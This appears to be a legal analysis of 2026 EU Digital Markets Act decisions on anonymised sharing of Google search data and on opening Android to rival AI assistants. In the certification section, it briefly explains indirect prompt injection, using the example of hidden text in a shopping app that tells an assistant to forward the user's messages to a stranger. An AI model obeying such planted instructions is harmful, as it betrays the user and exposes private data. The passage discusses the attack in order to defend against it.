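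The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) use the same techniques as the joint draft. The DSA's duty to protect minors can provide a legal ground for checking users' ages, but only as far as the check is necessary and proportionate, so platforms should avoid methods that reveal exactly who a user is. Where one law is stricter, it applies, so platforms may not show advertising based on profiles built from sensitive data, even if the GDPR would permit the processing. The main difference is that the EDPB wrote these guidelines alone, so the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the DSA, has not committed itself to them as it would by adopting the joint text.

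The Commission and the EDPB are also preparing joint guidelines on the AI Act and EU data protection law. That work was already under way when they launched the DMA draft in October 2025, according to the announcement republished by AZOP, the Croatian data protection authority, in *DMA and GDPR* (2025). One provision that needs explaining is the AI Act's new Article 4a on using sensitive data to correct bias, because data protection authorities will still have to decide whether a company has met the GDPR's conditions.

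## Google's search data: can it be shared without exposing people?

The Commission first applied the draft joint guidelines in a case about Google's search data. Article 6(11) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to share four kinds of search data, and so far this duty applies only to Google, the only gatekeeper with a designated search engine. The four kinds are query data (what people type), view data (the results Google shows them), ranking data (the position of each result on the page) and click data (what people do with the results). Under Recital 61 of the DMA, Google must not substantially degrade the quality or usefulness of the data when it anonymises them. Google's first attempt at anonymisation removed so much data that almost nobody wanted what was left.

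### Why rare queries matter most

Desfontaines, a privacy engineer whom the Commission paid to advise on the case, describes one of his own visits to Google in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. He typed "grand prix", clicked nothing, and then typed "grand prix attack", which is a chess opening. He left a chess.com page after 1.5 seconds, stayed on a Reddit page for 37.8 seconds and then settled on a video. A search engine can learn from this that some people who type "grand prix" are looking for chess rather than motor racing, and that the Reddit page was more useful than the chess.com one.

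Rivals need Google's data for unusual queries, not common ones like "capital of switzerland", because their own users type the unusual ones too rarely for them to learn from. About 15% of the queries Google sees each day are new. Over 13 months, between 80% and 90% of queries are each typed by only one user, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, a detailed account of the Commission's reasoning.

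Unusual queries are also the most revealing. They can contain a parcel number, a home address or a rare illness, and a series of them can identify someone even if no single query does. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs that replaced each user's name with a code. Journalists identified users by reading each person's queries together. One user had searched for numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper and a surname.

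### Google's first offer

Google opened a licensing programme on 6 March 2024, the day before the duty took effect. It released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It released the figures for a search result only if at least five signed-in users had seen it, counting across the whole EEA if necessary. These two thresholds removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries and 30% to 40% of all searches. Buyers received three-month totals that were on average four and a half months old. A full quarter's data cost the largest buyers about €9.9 million.

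Only one company took a licence, and it bought a small sample. Desfontaines calls the data "all but useless" for improving a search engine. *Anonymizing search click-and-query data while maintaining utility* (Jerome, 2026), a set of slides for the rival search engine DuckDuckGo, quotes Professor David Evans, who doubted that anyone who wanted to release useful data would choose Google's approach. Privacy researchers Francis and Dewes (2026) proposed a different method in *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data*. They estimated that Google left out more than 99% of distinct queries and about 42% of searches, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*. DuckDuckGo has donated to the site that published their article, but their figures are close to Google's own.

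Google removed so much because it tried to delete all personal data from the text of queries, including data about the people users were searching for. The Commission considers this more than Article 6(11) requires.

### Counting words instead of whole queries

The Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 applies the frequency threshold to the parts of a query. Every month Google must split up the last 13 months of queries from signed-in users in the EEA. Detection software first picks out names, addresses, phone numbers, bank account numbers and similar details, and keeps each as one unit. Google then splits the remaining text into single words. Any word or detail that more than 50 users have searched for goes on a list of permitted terms for five years, and Google may release a query only if everything in it is on the list.

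The table compares the two rules, using invented queries and numbers and an invented town, Veldam.

| Query | Users who typed exactly this | Users who searched for its rarest part | Google's old rule | Commission's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weather tomorrow | 9,000 | 200,000 | Released | Released |
| grand prix attack | 40 | 30,000 | Released | Released |
| bus from veldam to airport | 12 | 800 | Lost | Released |
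| can a vet in veldam lose licence for drinking | 1 | 800 | Lost | Released |
| anna verbruggen 14 molenweg veldam | 2 | 2 | Lost | Lost |
| parcel 7q4x99182 | 1 | 1 | Lost | Lost |

Google's old rule releases only two of the six queries, although those two account for nearly all the searches. On real data the rule also removed many searches, because real data contain far more one-off queries. The Commission's rule keeps the bus query, which could help a rival learn which timetable pages to show, and still removes the home address and the parcel number. On real data it removes between 10% and 20% of distinct queries.

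The query about the vet gets through because each of its words is common. If Veldam has only one vet, anyone who reads the query will suspect that vet of drinking. A worried customer could equally have typed it, but the suspicion would harm the vet either way. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* identifies this gap, and Google raised it during the proceeding. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026) takes its title from the reply that a query only one person has typed does not necessarily show who that person was. That is correct, but it does not address the harm to the person the query is about.

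In May 2026 Google offered to replace each rare query with the most similar common one. The Commission calculated that fewer than 10% of distinct queries would keep their original wording over 13 months. In one example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow". Google's method rated the two as 97% similar, although the second no longer shows that the person wanted a bus.

### The other technical layers

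Google must apply several more measures before it shares anything:

1. It removes account names, IP addresses, device identifiers and the exact time of each search, but keeps the day. It then ships the records in random order, so that a recipient receives loose queries and no search histories.
2. It deletes queries longer than 95% of the distinct queries in the same language, because long queries are more likely to be text that someone pasted by accident. For English the limit is between 50 and 75 characters.
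3. It replaces the user's location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people and the device with "desktop", "mobile" or "tablet". At least 1,000 signed-in users must have searched that day with the same region, language and type of device. If there are fewer, Google widens the region to the whole country, and if that is still not enough, it deletes the record.
4. It sorts exact durations, such as how long someone viewed a result, into broad ranges.
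5. It links up to three queries by the same person, but only if one refines another, for example after a click on "Did you mean".

The 1,000-user threshold is a minimum. The European Commission says that 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000, while Desfontaines gives 25,000. These layers make it much harder to reconstruct a series of queries like those in the AOL logs. They don't protect the vet, because the query itself includes the town's name.

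Within these limits, Google must share the same data it collects to improve its own search engine, including data from its AI-generated answers. Google removes the web addresses of adverts but must show where the adverts appeared and how users interacted with them. The Commission considers the Gemini assistant another way to access Google Search, but it left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks.

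### Who may receive the data

The Commission found that AI chatbots with a search function count as search engines and are entitled to search data, rejecting Google's argument that they are virtual assistants. The legal definition of a search engine covers any service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. The chatbot's language model writes the answer, but a separate component finds and ranks web pages, as in an ordinary search engine. The Commission's reading is convincing for the search component, and it limited what chatbot companies may do with the data accordingly.

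To qualify for the data, an applicant must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly EU users over the previous twelve months. It must also have offered search in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Google wanted a higher user minimum, but Article 6(11) entitles "any" search engine to the data.

Before it shares anything, Google may assess whether a recipient poses a serious security or data protection risk. It may reject companies under EU sanctions and companies controlled by a country that poses serious and structural risks. Signs of such a country include a lack of effective courts and laws that make companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to exploit them. Google may also reject a company that would send the data outside the EEA without equivalent protection. It can ask the Commission for an exemption under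 Article 10 on public security grounds.

Wolters Kluwer's article objects that public authorities, with help from intelligence services, normally judge whether an applicant is under foreign control, and that Google lacks the information to do so. Google also has a commercial interest in rejecting applicants. The Commission reduced the risk of Google rejecting them for commercial reasons by listing the permitted grounds for rejection. This fits its position in the iPhone decisions that the reasons for a gatekeeper's distrust must be verifiable.

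### Contracts, audits and the price

Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services. They may not use the data to train general-purpose AI models, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results. They must keep the data in a separate computing environment, where nobody can combine them with other data, and delete them after 13 months. Even an unsuccessful attempt to identify a user breaches the contract. If a recipient trains a ranking or retrieval model on the data, it must check before launch that the model doesn't reproduce records that could expose someone.

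An independent auditor must approve the recipient's safeguards before Google shares the full dataset, again within six months, and then every year. The Commission can order extra audits. Auditors can check logs and access controls, but they would struggle to detect an employee who reads a query on the screen and recognises a neighbour.

The Commission allows Google to recover the extra cost of sharing the data, plus a return no higher than Alphabet's average cost of capital. Google had wanted a price based on the value of the data. Suppose Google spends €6 million on setting up the system and expects six recipients. Each pays €1 million towards the setup, plus the costs of its own connection. If running the system costs €3 million a year, six recipients pay €500,000 each per year, but if only two take part, they pay €1.5 million each. These figures exclude the permitted return. Google may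 add a further margin in exceptional cases, for example if the recipient is as large as a gatekeeper, but never for small and medium-sized firms.

A low price for the data helps rivals but gives Google little reason to sell it. Wolters Kluwer's article warns that Google will therefore be tempted to delay, and criticises the Commission for not providing interim access while the price is unsettled.

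Google had to publish an application form by the end of August 2026, provide template licences and samples by September, and finish the dataset by November. Sharing starts in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Recipients will get daily batches of data that is at least seven days old, for up to five years.

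### When is the risk "insignificant"?

No combination of these measures eliminates the risk of identification, and EU law doesn't require that. The leading recent judgment is *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, CJEU, 4 September 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

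The CJEU held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. They are personal data for a party that has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify people. A means doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort, so that the risk of identification is insignificant. But the CJEU sided with the EDPS on the SRB's duty to inform people, because that duty depended on what the SRB knew when it collected the comments, and the SRB still had the names.

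This test supports the Commission's decision to look at what recipients of search data can realistically do, including what their contracts and audits prevent. But it also works against the Commission, because a rival search engine has far better means of identifying people than Deloitte had. Many people use both Google and the rival, and the rival has its own logs, so the ban on combining the data is very important.

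Google argues that anonymisation must make identification practically impossible before the data leave its servers, so contracts cannot make up for weak technical protection. The judgment counts against the strictest form of this argument because it takes legal prohibitions into account. A contract is weaker than a prohibition in legislation, but the Commission's binding decision requires these contracts. Contracts do not bind someone who steals the data, so the technical measures still have to protect people reasonably well on their own.

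Nobody has put a number on "insignificant". If one record in a million identified someone, a file of 30 billion records, the size of Google's old quarterly dataset, would contain 30,000 of them. The Commission's experts used three tests instead. They considered the technical measures too weak if an attacker had a significant chance of finding a chosen person's searches or of identifying who made a randomly chosen search, or could identify many people by fairly simple methods. In each case, the attacker also had to be able to identify people with high certainty. Under these tests, a few identifiable records are acceptable if the contracts deal with the remaining risk.

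It is disputed whether the DMA sets a lower standard for anonymisation than the GDPR. Wolters Kluwer's article argues that it must not, because special regimes could otherwise weaken a fundamental right whenever the legislature had a strong enough economic interest. CIPL's *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026) also calls for one standard. The gap is narrowing, because the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, published for comment in July 2026, accept that anonymity can depend on context (digidata, *Anonymisation, Two Ways*). Recital 61 of the DMA also uses nearly the same definition as the GDPR's recital on anonymous data, so a single standard is the better reading. On that reading, the Commission's method has to pass the GDPR test on the facts.

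### Google's two-hour test

In spring 2026 a Google scientist, Sergei Vassilvitskii, told the Commission that his team had needed less than two hours to break the privacy measures the Commission proposed in April, according to The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU*. Google told journalists that it had linked queries, including some about pregnancy, to named users.

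The Commission replied that 10 to 15 engineers, with outside experts and a lot of computing power, had worked on the tests for at least two months in all. It also said that they faced none of the security controls that the contracts require, and that they presented selected worst cases. Desfontaines adds that Google mostly did not check whether its identifications were correct. These are fair criticisms of the two-hour figure, but Google had found real weaknesses. After Google's tests, the Commission enlarged the regions, removed more advertising data and raised the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000.

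Google also found about 2,400 queries containing a name and an exact address in one week of EEA data, before applying the 50-user threshold. That rate would produce about 125,000 a year, although the threshold should remove most private addresses. The Commission considers such queries exceedingly rare.

The Commission's own experts tested whether an attacker could link separate queries by the same person. They used a language model to generate 30,000 possible series and examined the five most sensitive by hand. None directly identified anyone, but five series are too few to establish much. In groups of 1,000 queries, the chance of correctly linking queries on similar topics was as low as 10%, and for unrelated queries the results were close to random guessing. The result for unrelated queries is more reassuring, because such queries exposed people in the AOL logs.

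Google criticised the experts for testing mainly English queries from a single day. It also found an error in their report, which gave a success rate of 20% for very similar queries in groups of 5,000 instead of about 50%. A better language model may link more queries than the one the experts used. The Commission has promised a review within two years and can reopen the decision earlier if independent tests show that the anonymisation is failing.

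Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Desfontaines, who once led an anonymisation team at Google, was a paid adviser to the Commission. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation and confirmed paying several respondents for taking part. Independent testing would therefore be more useful than further tests by either side.

### The EDPB's letter

The Commission asked the EDPB for comments on 16 April 2026, and Talus replied 19 days later, on 5 May, so consultation can fit within the six-month deadline for specification decisions. The Commission adopted most of the EDPB's suggestions in its final decision.

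| EDPB's point | Final decision |
|---|---|
| Article 6(11) requires Google to anonymise only the data of the person searching. The GDPR still protects everyone else in the data, and Google and the recipient are each responsible for their own processing. | Kept |
| The text should state that technical measures play a prominent role in reducing the risk. | Adopted almost word for word |
| Contracts should deal only with the risk that remains after the technical measures. | The Commission explains the contracts this way, but the measures no longer mention a "residual" level |
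| The measures should state clearly which data they cover. | Narrower list, but PPC Land describes the required query data as a minimum |
| Including AI chatbots affects how recipients may reuse the data and identify people. The EDPB had first understood that recipients could train any AI model on the data. | Ban on training general-purpose models, and checks on other models before launch |
| The Commission should monitor closely how the measures work in practice. | Audits and a review within two years |

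Sharing search data can affect people who have never used Google. If someone searches for a neighbour's name and the word "bankruptcy", Google must hide who searched but may release the neighbour's name if enough people have searched for it. The recipient must then handle the neighbour's data under the GDPR, though the neighbour will probably never know that it was shared.

Talus also cautioned that the EDPB had little time and information, so its comments are not a general endorsement, and that the measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances. National data protection authorities keep their powers over Google and the recipients, so the Irish authority could still examine whether Google's dataset is anonymous enough. If it found that the data was not, Google would face contradictory orders unless the Commission changed its decision. The EDPB's involvement makes such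 a conflict less likely, because the Irish authority is one of its members, but the letter would not prevent it.

### Google's court action

Google challenged the decision before the General Court in September 2026, along with the Android decision issued the same day. Oliver Bethell, its senior competition director, argues that people ask Google about illnesses and relationships, and that sharing such queries without adequate safeguards could cause "irreversible harm" to their privacy (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). Google also complains that users would not know about the sharing or consent to it (Euronews, 2026, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*).

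Google says the decision forces it to share people's "private search history", according to *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026). That is misleading, because recipients get only separate queries and chains of at most three queries. Google's complaint about consent is also weak, since the DMA requires anonymisation here and does not make sharing depend on consent. If users do not know about the sharing, Google can tell them who the recipients are, and *EDPS v SRB* suggests that it must, because the data remain personal data for Google.

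Google has a better argument about how the Commission reached its decision. In May 2026 it asked the Commission to remove anonymisation from the proceeding, and in June it proposed 60 days to develop a method with a panel of privacy experts, followed by 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused because the DMA sets a six-month limit without exceptions. An independent test before the decision would have been very useful. But Google contributed to the shortage of time, because the Commission's experts asked for test data on 11 February and could not use them until 8 April. Google also complains that the Commission withheld the minutes of its meetings with the EDPB. During the proceeding, Google argued that the duty to share data amounts to expropriation, because rivals could use the data to imitate its algorithms. The Commission answers that Google has to share data, not its algorithms.

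Google has also asked the court to suspend the decision, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The request matters because a judgment would not come until about spring 2029 if the case moved at the pace of Apple's case over its gatekeeper status. To win a suspension, Google has to show that its case is at least arguable, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that the balance of interests favours a suspension. The harm has to be Google's own, such as the loss of trade secrets. Harm to users counts only in the balance of interests.

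An earlier Amazon case is discouraging for Google. In March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice refused to suspend Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an archive of its advertisements. The Vice-President accepted that Amazon would probably suffer irreparable harm but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law without years of delay. Google can also cite its users' privacy, which Amazon could not do to the same extent. The Commission can reply that only audited companies will receive Google's data, whereas Amazon had to publish its data to everyone. Unless the court grants a suspension, Google must begin sharing data in January 2027, while its main challenge continues.

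## Google Android: opening the phone to rival AI assistants

Google can remove names and exact times from search data before sharing it, but an AI assistant working on someone's phone needs data that identifies the user. To order groceries, for example, it has to know who the user is and where they live. The Android decision therefore relies on other protections, mainly the user's consent and a check on the company behind the assistant.

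### From the opening to the decision

The European Commission (2026) opened case DMA.100220 on 27 January 2026, nearly two years after Google's duties under the DMA took effect. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. They can install other companies' assistants, but the Commission found that Google kept many of the most useful functions, such as acting in other apps, almost exclusively for Gemini. Most people carry only one phone, so a rival that cannot use these functions on Android has no other way to offer them to those users. Speed also mattered because, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) notes, case-by-case antitrust enforcement can take a decade to produce remedies, and by then users would probably have settled on an assistant.

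On 27 April the Commission sent Google its preliminary findings and published draft measures, with comments due by 13 May. According to its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* page, the Commission particularly wanted to hear from AI companies and phone makers about whether the measures would work in practice, whether anything was missing and whether the timetable was realistic. Respondents had sixteen days to answer these questions about thirteen features, which is very little time.

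The Commission counts eleven features in its final decision of 16 July. Alba Ribera Martínez, a competition law scholar who compared the two texts for Wolters Kluwer, counts twelve because she considers that "integration with first-party services" survived under another name. That feature would have let an assistant retrieve information from Google's own services. The Commission doesn't list it, but part of it survives within another feature, which opens eight Google apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps. The Commission dropped the separate feature for proactive suggestions, which are tips that appear before the user asks for anything, but rivals will still be able to offer their own.

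### The eleven features in one grocery order

The Commission sorts the features into four groups: invocation, context, actions and resources. An assistant needs something from each group to complete even a simple task. Suppose Ilse's flatmate Tom has sent her a request in a chat app. While cooking, with flour on her hands, she tells a rival assistant, "Order what's on my shopping list, and whatever Tom asked for."

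Ilse first has to activate the assistant, a step the Commission calls invocation. With always-on hotword detection, a low-power chip in the phone listens for a set phrase and wakes the main processor when it detects a likely match. Google has reserved this for its own phrases, such as "Hey Google". A rival will be able to use its own phrase, which must work even when the screen is off or the phone is saving battery. If Ilse's hands were clean, she could hold down the home button instead. The assistant would then open over whatever she was doing and receive information about what was on the screen. Google is no longer allowed to reserve this shortcut for its own services, such as Circle to Search.

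The assistant then needs context to work out what is on the list and what Tom wanted. Centralised access to apps' data lets it search in one place the data that apps store on the phone and have chosen to share. Google's services already do this through a system called AppSearch. Context-aware intelligence lets it use information such as the screen's contents or the phone's location to offer help unprompted. It could suggest adding milk to the list as soon as Tom's message arrives. Access to ambient data gives it a live stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers, so Ilse could show it an empty egg box.

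If the supermarket's app has made a task such as "add to basket" available to assistants, the assistant can then call that task directly through structured on-device integration. If not, it can use screen automation to tap through the app in the background. It can also change the phone's settings through system integration, for example to turn on "do not disturb" when her guests arrive.

All this takes computing resources. The assistant can use the AI models already built into Android, including Google's Gemini Nano, and Google must let them perform as well for rivals as for its own services. Rivals can also install their own models on the same terms as Google and share them with other apps. The assistant can run in the background, so it keeps working after Ilse puts the phone away.

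Google must provide all this on every Android phone, including those from other manufacturers, let developers test it before launch and help them with technical problems. When Google adds a function to one of the eleven features for its own services, rivals must get it at the same time. The features must arrive with the next major version, Android 18, and by 1 August 2027. Google has until Android 19 and 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Until then, it may presumably limit a phone to one wake word at a time, so someone who wants to try a rival would have to give up "Hey Google".

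### Certification for five features

The Commission lets Google restrict access to five of the eleven features:

- screen automation;
- structured on-device integration;
- system integration;
- centralised access to apps' data;
- context-aware intelligence.

Google may require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before it can use any of these features. The Commission calls these circumstances exceptional because of "the sensitive nature of some of the features". The conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google may not add commercial ones, such as a fee or a share of revenue.

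As Ribera Martínez describes them, the measures give Google a larger role in certifying AI assistants than the Commission suggests when it says that independent third parties will do so along with Google. Google sets up the certification process and writes its criteria. It may certify assistants itself or leave this to a trusted certification authority that it has approved. An assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant". Other services can ask for access to the same features through a separate process.

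Paragraph 125 of the measures lists three kinds of criteria. The first concerns what the assistant can do. It must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what users want and act on it autonomously, which would exclude a simple voice-command app. The second concerns the risks of the assistant and its underlying model, and requires the assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The third concerns the developer's reputation. A developer may have to show that it keeps up with newly discovered AI weaknesses and has processes for checking how well its assistant withstands them.

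Agentic risks arise when software acts for people as well as answering them. One of the main ones is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a language model is working on. This can work because the model receives that material and its user's instructions as the same kind of input. For example, a product description in the supermarket's app might contain instructions, invisible to Ilse, to forward her latest messages to a stranger. A badly protected assistant could follow them. The risk grows with the assistant's access, because one that can only chat has no messages to forward.

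Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 so that the Commission and other companies can comment. The final terms are due on 1 May, when Google must start accepting applications. Each assessment may take no longer than four weeks, so an assistant that applies on the first day should have an answer by 29 May, nine weeks before the last date for opening the features. That is enough for an applicant that passes, but it leaves very little time for one that fails and has to redesign its product.

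Google can also suspend a certified assistant from the five features, but paragraph 131 requires "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has engaged in practices that can cause users immediate harm. A company can appeal a decision on its certification under paragraph 134, but Google appoints the body that hears the appeal.

Surprisingly, an assistant needs certification to dim the screen, which counts as system integration, but not to receive the live stream from the microphone and camera, which Google may not restrict. The Commission may have reasoned that the new access adds less risk because Android already lets ordinary apps use the microphone and camera with the user's permission. The rules for ambient data also hold assistants to the same consent and awareness conditions as Google. Even so, the list of features that require certification depends more on an assistant's power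 to act and search across apps than on how sensitive the data is.

The AI models built into Android are also outside the list. In its response to the draft, Apple (2026) complained that Google would have to open them to everyone, including companies with a record of ignoring safety, and could not shut out a bad actor. The final measures only partly address this complaint. They cover only models that Google already makes available to other companies, so the main change is equal performance. But the new power to suspend concerns the five restricted features, so Google would need another basis for cutting off a company that misuses the models.

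### What changed from the Apple decision and the draft

The certification scheme is the biggest difference between the final measures and both earlier texts.

| | Apple, connected devices (March 2025) | Android draft (April 2026) | Android decision (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Who gets access | Any maker of a connected device | Any app, with the user's consent | Any app for six features; Google may require certification for five |
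| How exact the duty is | Some figures, such as speed and delay for the direct Wi-Fi link | Named interfaces and components, few figures | Mostly results, with fewer named interfaces |
| Deadlines | End of 2025 to June 2027 | From early 2027 | 1 August 2027; several wake words at once by 1 August 2028 |

The April draft was already less exact than the Apple decision. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* gives voice activation as an example. The draft listed the components Google had to open but did not specify how fast or reliably a rival's wake word had to work. The article suggests that AI performance may be harder to put into numbers than the speed of a Wi-Fi link.

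The draft told Google to create or open an application programming interface (API), a documented set of commands that other programs can call, so that rivals could install their own wake-word models. The final text only requires Google to give them "the ability" to do so. Ribera Martínez objects that anyone can test an API by calling it and comparing the result with the documentation, whereas the Commission will have to study how assistants behave on real phones to find out whether they have the same abilities as Gemini. Google still has a general duty to supply complete and accurate APIs, but only where access to them is relevant to the measures.

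Her concern about the cost of supervision is justified, but the looser duty to achieve equal results also covers a gatekeeper that supplies every interface on a list while making them slow or awkward to use. The European Commission also expects Google to keep changing these features, so a list of named interfaces would soon be obsolete.

The loss of transparency is harder to defend. Under the draft, Google would have given the Commission publishable versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. Under the final text, it must do this automatically only for the final report on each feature, and for the others only if the Commission asks. Ribera Martínez borrows a distinction from the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz between "fire alarm" oversight, in which outsiders watch and alert the authority, and "police patrol" oversight, in which the authority looks for problems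 itself. Fire alarm oversight takes fewer of the regulator's resources. Rivals can still alert the Commission to problems because they will be testing the features themselves, but they will find it harder to anticipate delays.

### Does Google now choose its competitors?

Ribera Martínez mainly criticises the Commission for handing back discretion it took away from Apple in 2025, when it rejected distrust as a ground for refusing access. In her view, most of the new criteria are indirectly about trust. A laboratory can check whether a device encrypts its connection, but nobody can measure whether a developer "remains abreast of emerging AI-based vulnerabilities" in the same way. The five restricted features are also almost exactly the ones that matter most to a competing assistant, because they let it perceive and act. Without a certificate, a rival can hear its wake word and run in the background,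 but it can't place Ilse's order as Gemini can.

She also criticises the power to suspend. The measures do not define the standard a "consistent" body of evidence must meet, and Google's automated tools for detecting harmful apps have a record of false alarms. A wrongful suspension could do lasting damage, because a user whose assistant stops working for a month may well switch to Gemini and stay there.

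The Commission replies briefly that the features are sensitive, so some conditions on access are reasonable as long as they are objective and do not discriminate. In its July press release, it promised "robust safeguards" for privacy, security and the integrity of devices. The 32 pages of measures it published first contain the instructions to Google but not the full reasoning, which belongs in the decision.

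A requirement that AI assistants withstand prompt injection fits the integrity exception, even on the Commission's narrow 2025 reading of it. If an assistant obeys a stranger's hidden instructions while it controls other apps, the phone no longer works as it should, which threatens the integrity of the system.

The privacy standards fit less well, because the Commission did not accept data protection as a justification in the Apple case. The best way to reconcile the two decisions is probably to treat the standards as part of Google's own duty to comply with the GDPR, as the draft joint guidelines do for some protections on apps. On this view, Google could demand only the privacy protection the law requires it to demand. But this doesn't easily explain why Apple could not have set up a similar scheme for the makers of watches that receive the text of notifications.

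How much discretion Google has depends on terms it has yet to publish. A criterion such as "hardened against agentic risks" could become a published set of attacks that an assistant must resist, with a pass mark, so that any competent laboratory could run the test. It could also remain a general phrase that Google's staff apply case by case. The consultation in February 2027 is the best opportunity to prevent the vaguer outcome. Non-discrimination should also mean that Gemini has to pass the same test, and the scheme would be far more credible if someone other than Google ran the test and published the result.

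*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from EPICENTER, a network of European think tanks, proposed a different solution in April, before the Commission published its draft. It recommended open access at the level of ordinary apps, and deep access to the system only with certification under the CRA. The Commission adopted a similar two-level structure but left certification to Google and bodies Google approves. A certificate under EU legislation would have left Google less discretion, but the CRA's main requirements will not yet apply when Google has to open the features.

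### What the assistant reads about other people

Certification decides which companies get access, while the GDPR governs how much they may read once they have it. Suppose Tom's message says, "We're out of milk. The clinic called, my test was positive. Please don't tell anyone yet." The assistant needs only the word "milk" to complete the order.

Data minimisation restricts the company behind the assistant to what the order requires. There are several ways to find the word "milk":

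1. The chat app offers a search function to assistants and returns only the sentence about groceries.
2. The assistant opens the chat in a virtual window, a model on the phone picks out "milk", and the phone immediately discards the rest.
3. The assistant sends an image of the whole chat to the company's servers, which extract the word and keep the image to improve the service.

Ilse gets her milk with each method. If the first or second method works about as well as the third, the company will struggle to show that it needed the image, and will find it even harder to justify keeping it for another purpose. Data minimisation therefore favours structured integration, where the app passes on a particular piece of information, over screen automation, where the assistant sees everything a person would see. It also favours models on the phone over models in a data centre. The DMA decision supports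 this GDPR principle by giving rivals access to the on-device models that make the second method practical.

The medical result adds to the problem, because the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that moment, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. An image of a chat is such a set. A strict reading would make it almost impossible for any assistant, including Gemini, to read a screen that might contain someone else's messages. Courts may adopt a milder reading for software that searches a screen on the phone and retains nothing, but no company can be sure of that yet.

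### What consent can and cannot cover

The Commission relies heavily on the user's choice. Ilse decides which assistants to install and which features each may use, and the Commission points out that she can choose one with better privacy protection. Her consent can cover her own data, such as her shopping list, address and location, if the company tells her what it will do with the data and she can refuse or withdraw consent.

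The user's consent cannot cover Tom's data, since nobody can consent for another adult without that person's authorisation. The company needs another legal ground to process his message, most likely its legitimate interest in providing the service. The GDPR accepts this ground only if the processing is necessary and Tom's interests do not outweigh the company's. Reading one sentence about milk would probably meet these conditions, but storing his conversations probably would not, because people who write to a flatmate don't expect an AI company to keep a copy. Legitimate interest is not among the exceptions that allow the processing of health data, so the company cannot rely on it for the test result.

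Ilse's consent also doesn't release the company from data minimisation, so even if she taps "allow" for everything on her screen, it may not collect more than its task requires. She may also have tapped it without much thought. Apple argues that people cannot understand and manage lasting permissions that several apps hold at once across the whole phone. Someone who installs three assistants and has to decide separately on eleven features for each would face 33 decisions. Apple also says that the GDPR introduced several legal grounds to avoid relying too much on consent. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced already had them, but Apple's point about consent is still valid.

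Google's consent screens raise a problem because the decision forbids needless friction for rivals, while valid consent requires users to stop and understand what they are agreeing to. If Gemini comes preinstalled and asks for consent once, a rival that has to show five warnings will lose users at each one. Google can solve this by showing the same warnings for Gemini. As in the iPhone cases, equal treatment allows strict protections as long as the gatekeeper also applies them to its own services.

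Apps also decide what they share with assistants through centralised data access and structured integration, but for screen automation the European Commission mentions only the user's consent. An assistant could therefore read a chat app's messages from the screen even if the app has refused to share them. The user could prevent this by keeping the assistant out of that app, if Google's design allows such a choice.

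### Who answers for the data

For most of the grocery order, the company behind the assistant is the controller under the GDPR, meaning the party that decides on the processing and is responsible for it. The GDPR largely doesn't apply to Ilse because it exempts purely personal and household activities, but that exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the means for them. If the assistant sends everything to the company's servers, the company is clearly responsible. If a model on the phone reads everything and the company never receives the content, the company's role is less certain. It could still be a controller, because the CJEU has held in other cases that a company can be one without having access to the data.

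Google is the controller for what Gemini does. Its responsibility for a rival's assistant is less clear, because the draft joint guidelines have no section on Article 6(7). If their approach to apps applied by analogy, Google would have to provide access securely, and the rival would be responsible for the data it reads. Google would then have no general right to police a rival's compliance with the GDPR, yet the certification scheme lets it check privacy standards in advance. A rival could therefore fail Google's privacy check even if a data protection authority would consider it compliant. The measures should at least stop Google from demanding more than the GDPR does, but the Commission does not promise this in its explanation.

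Tom could complain only if he learned that an assistant had read his message. The GDPR normally requires companies to inform people whose data they obtain from someone else, but makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company that keeps nothing about Tom can't easily contact him, and collecting his details to inform him would make the intrusion worse. He will probably never find out, so his protection has to come from the assistant's design.

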